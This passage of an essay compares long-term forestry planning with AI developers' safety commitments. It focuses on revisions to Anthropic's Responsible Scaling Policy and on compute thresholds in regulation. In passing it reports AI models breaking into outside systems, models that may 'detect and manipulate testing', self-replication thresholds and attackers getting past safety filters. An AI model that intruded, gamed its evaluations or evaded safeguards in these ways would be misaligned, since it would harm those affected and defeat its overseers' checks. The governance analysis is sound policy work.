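Nineteenth-century foresters could not have foreseen climate change, and the droughts killed beech as well as spruce. But in the 1880s some German foresters were already warning about disease and poor soil in single-species stands. Each new planting committed the land to spruce for another 80 years, and the plantations kept earning money until the beetles came.

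### Japan's unthinned cedars

After the Second World War, Japan's government subsidised planting cedar and cypress on hillsides that loggers had stripped, and often in place of natural broadleaf woods. Planted forests now cover about 10 million hectares, around 40% of the country's forest. The seedlings are planted so densely, commonly about 3,000 to a hectare, that somebody has to thin them several times before the remaining trees can grow thick trunks.

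Owners expected timber sales to pay for this work. But Japan opened its market to foreign wood in the early 1960s, and the share of its wood that came from domestic forests fell from over 85% in 1960 to under 20% around 2000. Because thinning often cost more than the wood was worth and young people were leaving the villages, many owners stopped doing the work. Their plantations became dark and crowded, with little growing on the ground to hold the soil in place.

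This kind of neglect is common. FAO lists poor after-care among the causes of disappointing teak plantations in India. In Romania, where foresters thin less than in Germany, production forests yield about 20% less wood on similarly fertile land.

In Japan the planting also harmed people who had nothing to do with forestry. Cedars produce large amounts of pollen once they are about 30 years old, and the post-war trees reached that age at about the same time. In national surveys of ear, nose and throat doctors and their families, 16% had cedar pollen allergy in 1998, 27% in 2008 and 39% in 2019. Doctors' families may be quicker to recognise an allergy, and the number of trees is probably not the only cause of the rise. In 2023 the government announced that it would cut the area of pollen-producing cedar by a fifth within ten years.

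The owners had planted what the government asked for. The subsidies paid for planting, while the decades of work that followed depended on the price of timber.

### Counting seedlings

Some planting drives do not even aim to create a forest that somebody will look after. On 11 November 2019, Turkish volunteers planted 11 million trees in a day. About three months later, a forestry workers' union inspected some of the sites and said that up to 90% of the saplings there had died, while the government said that 95% were healthy. The organisers had met their target of 11 million on the first day, but it counted only trees planted, so it could not be used to resolve the disagreement.

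Better measurements show that heavy losses are normal. In 2022, Lindsay Banin and colleagues combined results from 176 restoration sites in tropical and subtropical Asia. On average, 18% of the saplings died within a year and 44% within five. At that rate, about 560,000 of every million planted would survive five years, though survival varied widely between sites.

Survival can also be the wrong measure. At the original spacing on Visingsö, a hectare held about 1,540 young oaks. Karlsson and colleagues give 40 to 52 a hectare for the final stand, so foresters meant to keep only about 3%. If 90% had survived, the foresters would have been neglecting their job. Someone has to go back and check whether the right number of healthy trees is standing at each age.

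### The same faults in AI commitments

Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for any model with early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not call for those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further tests, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If Anthropic was right, keeping the old rule would have been like planting more oaks for warships after the *Monitor*, because security staff would have spent their time guarding against a minor danger. Anyone in Sweden could see that navies were switching to iron, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that the safeguards weren't needed.

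Having similar plans across the industry is a risk too. Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so a danger Anthropic overlooked could be missing from most of them.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections for released models mainly guard against chemical and biological weapons. The February 2026 rewrite of its framework dropped the references to cyberattacks, which Anthropic had been assessing as a possible category, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for the change. Five months later OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then discovered break-ins by its own models. Most other developers' frameworks do cover cyberattacks, but so did OpenAI's, which shows that naming a danger in a framework is not enough to prevent it.

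Safeguards also need regular upkeep, much as forests need thinning. Attackers keep finding new ways past the filters that block dangerous requests, so a filter that worked in 2025 may be useless in 2027 unless someone keeps testing and repairing it. Anthropic rewards outsiders who find weaknesses and makes one official responsible for ensuring the policy has enough resources, but it sets no minimum for those resources. Williams and Freund suggest that it could commit to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. OpenAI's 20% promise to its superalignment team shows that setting a number doesn't guarantee the resources, but people could at least complain that the team had not received what it was promised.

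Computing-power thresholds are the clearest example of counting the wrong thing. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26. Legislators wanted to regulate dangerous abilities, but computing power is only a rough guide to them.

Anthropic's policy gives an example in which developers use three times as much computing power each year and also become three times as efficient at using it. At those rates, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today could be matched in three years with 27 times fewer, or about 3.7 × 10^23, which is far below the European threshold, so the law would miss it. A developer that uses 10^25 operations today would by then use 2.7 × 10^26, and both laws would cover models that had become quite ordinary.

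Computing power is still useful as a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and the figure is hard to dispute. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation and classify a model below it as a systemic risk. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

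Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly, but they become less useful as models learn to recognise them. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can always rule out sabotage by its models, partly because the models may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing".

### Should developers be free to revise?

The best argument for revising a commitment is that people who write one early have to guess. Anthropic, for example, found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It sometimes could not tell whether a model had crossed one, which made the thresholds less useful for persuading governments and other companies to act.

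Forest plans also go out of date. *Tree growth on the fast track* reports that trees in Central Europe now reach a given size 20 to 30 years earlier than they used to, which makes the old tables of growth by age obsolete. If annual growth in the forest from the earlier examples rose by 10 to 30% from 5,000 m³, a forester who kept using the old figure would leave 500 to 1,500 m³ of new wood uncut every year. The larger cut would also need regular review, because severe droughts increasingly interrupt this faster growth, according to *Forest growth in Europe shows diverging large regional trends*.

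A strict rule can also make people less honest. Williams and Freund report the argument that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the pause commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, since the escape clause would have tempted the company to play down the risk its models added.

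The counterargument is that flexibility also makes promises easier to abandon. Under the new policy, Anthropic can say openly that a model is dangerous, partly because saying so now obliges it to do much less than before. Anthropic could instead have kept its threshold and let someone else decide when a model had crossed it, much as the German states left long-term forest plans to separate commissioners.

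Vaguer rules are also harder to enforce. Anthropic now thinks listing specific controls for future models is "overly rigid", and wants developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe. It admits that developers may differ widely on what counts as a strong argument. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer usually judge whether Anthropic's own argument is good enough.

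Both sides have a point, but they are mostly talking about different parts of a commitment. Ambiguous test results are a reason to change the tests, and perhaps to move a threshold, but a poor reason to drop the promise to wait until safeguards are ready. Anthropic justified dropping that promise mainly by citing its rivals' behaviour.

### Aim, rule and method

Forest plans that last tend to separate their aim, rule and methods. The aim, such as supplying wood indefinitely, stays fixed. The rule turns that aim into a limit on felling, and officials can change the rule only by a set procedure. The methods, such as which trees to plant and how to measure growth, can be revised every 10 to 15 years, after a new inventory.

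AI developers do not usually divide their policies like this, but they could. The table shows how they might divide a policy on safeguards against biological weapons. The aim is adapted from Anthropic's recommendations to the industry, and the rule and procedures are illustrative examples.

| Level | Forest plan | AI commitment | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Supply wood indefinitely | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model | The board and an independent body, after public notice |
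| Rule | Allowable-cut formula | No release unless filters stop at least 99% of expert attempts to get dangerous help | An independent body, with published reasons |
| Method | Growth measurements, species, thinning | The tests, the design of the filters, rewards for finding weaknesses | Safety staff, after each new round of tests |

Suppose testers discover a trick that gets past the filters 15% of the time. Safety staff should be able to retrain the filters and add the trick to the tests that same week, without asking the board. The rule still requires 99%, so the next model has to wait until the filters meet that figure again. If the company wants to lower the figure to 85% so it can release the model anyway, it is changing the rule and has to give its reasons to somebody who can refuse.

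A change of method can also loosen the rule without changing its wording. Suppose the staff replace the old test with one that happens to be easier. The filters stop 99% of attempts on the new test but would have stopped only 92% on the old one. The company still meets its rule as written. The same thing happened in the overcut forest when a new owner shortened the rotation and turned a shortage of wood into a surplus.

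To prevent this, the company could run both tests on the same model before it retires the old test. Foresters value such overlaps because changes in how they measure trees have made many old records hard to compare. If a model would fail the old test and pass the new one, the company should treat the switch as a change of rule. The old test may have been wrong, in which case the company can explain why and get approval.

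The aim has to be broad enough to outlast particular technologies. "Oak for warships" was too narrow, and Sweden would have done better with "valuable timber for whatever the country needs". But an aim can be so broad that it rules nothing out. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable in absolute terms, whatever other developers did. The current policy refers to ensuring that the benefits of its models exceed their costs, which a company could claim of almost any product it wanted to sell.

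Anthropic's written rules for amending the policy require the same steps at all of these levels, whether a change corrects a spelling mistake or abandons the policy's central promise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### How often to revise

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The table lists one change from each revision, classified by the levels above. Many revisions made changes at more than one level.

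| Version | Date | Days since the last | One of the changes | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | | | |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Stopped fixing tests in advance | Method |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Rule |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders | Rule |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Dropped the commitment to an absolute standard of risk | Aim |
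| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Reworded the threshold for automated research | Rule |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Let the Trust request outside reviews | Rule |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Reworded the threshold for novel weapons | Rule |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Stopped giving all regular-clearance staff the unredacted Risk Reports | Rule |

Anthropic revised its policy every 128 days on average, about 28 times as often as a forester on a ten-year cycle. Some of the difference is reasonable, because AI models can change a great deal in four months and a forest changes little. Several revisions were also improvements, such as the one that gave the Trust the power to request reviews. Version 3.4 still guarantees the full reports to at least 200 employees, and Anthropic gave the company's growth as one reason for limiting access to them.

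The problem is that so many of the revisions changed rules. Foresters take a new inventory every decade, but they calculate the limit on felling in much the same way for far longer. Anthropic worded its threshold for automated research three different ways in five months, although it described the threshold as difficult to pin down and no doubt wanted to get it right. Employees can hardly plan their work around a threshold that may change before they reach it, and outsiders have trouble following the changes.

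Revising too often can also make the inventory worse. Anthropic originally set three months between rounds of tests, which left its teams running tests when they should have been improving them. It then extended the interval to six months, or less if a model's effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, had grown fourfold. That trigger is a good idea because it ties the next inventory to how much the models have changed. Foresters do something similar when they take a new inventory after a big storm instead of waiting for the tenth year.

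It would be better for developers to review their rules on a fixed date each year. That would make it harder to loosen a rule just before a model was due to meet it, as Anthropic did with its security standard in May 2025. Anthropic already says it will try not to make its published safety goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them, and it could apply the same principle to its rules. Developers could still tighten a rule at any time. They may also need to loosen a rule early if they find it is doing harm, but that exception could require the Trust's approval and expire at the next review unless the Trust renewed it.
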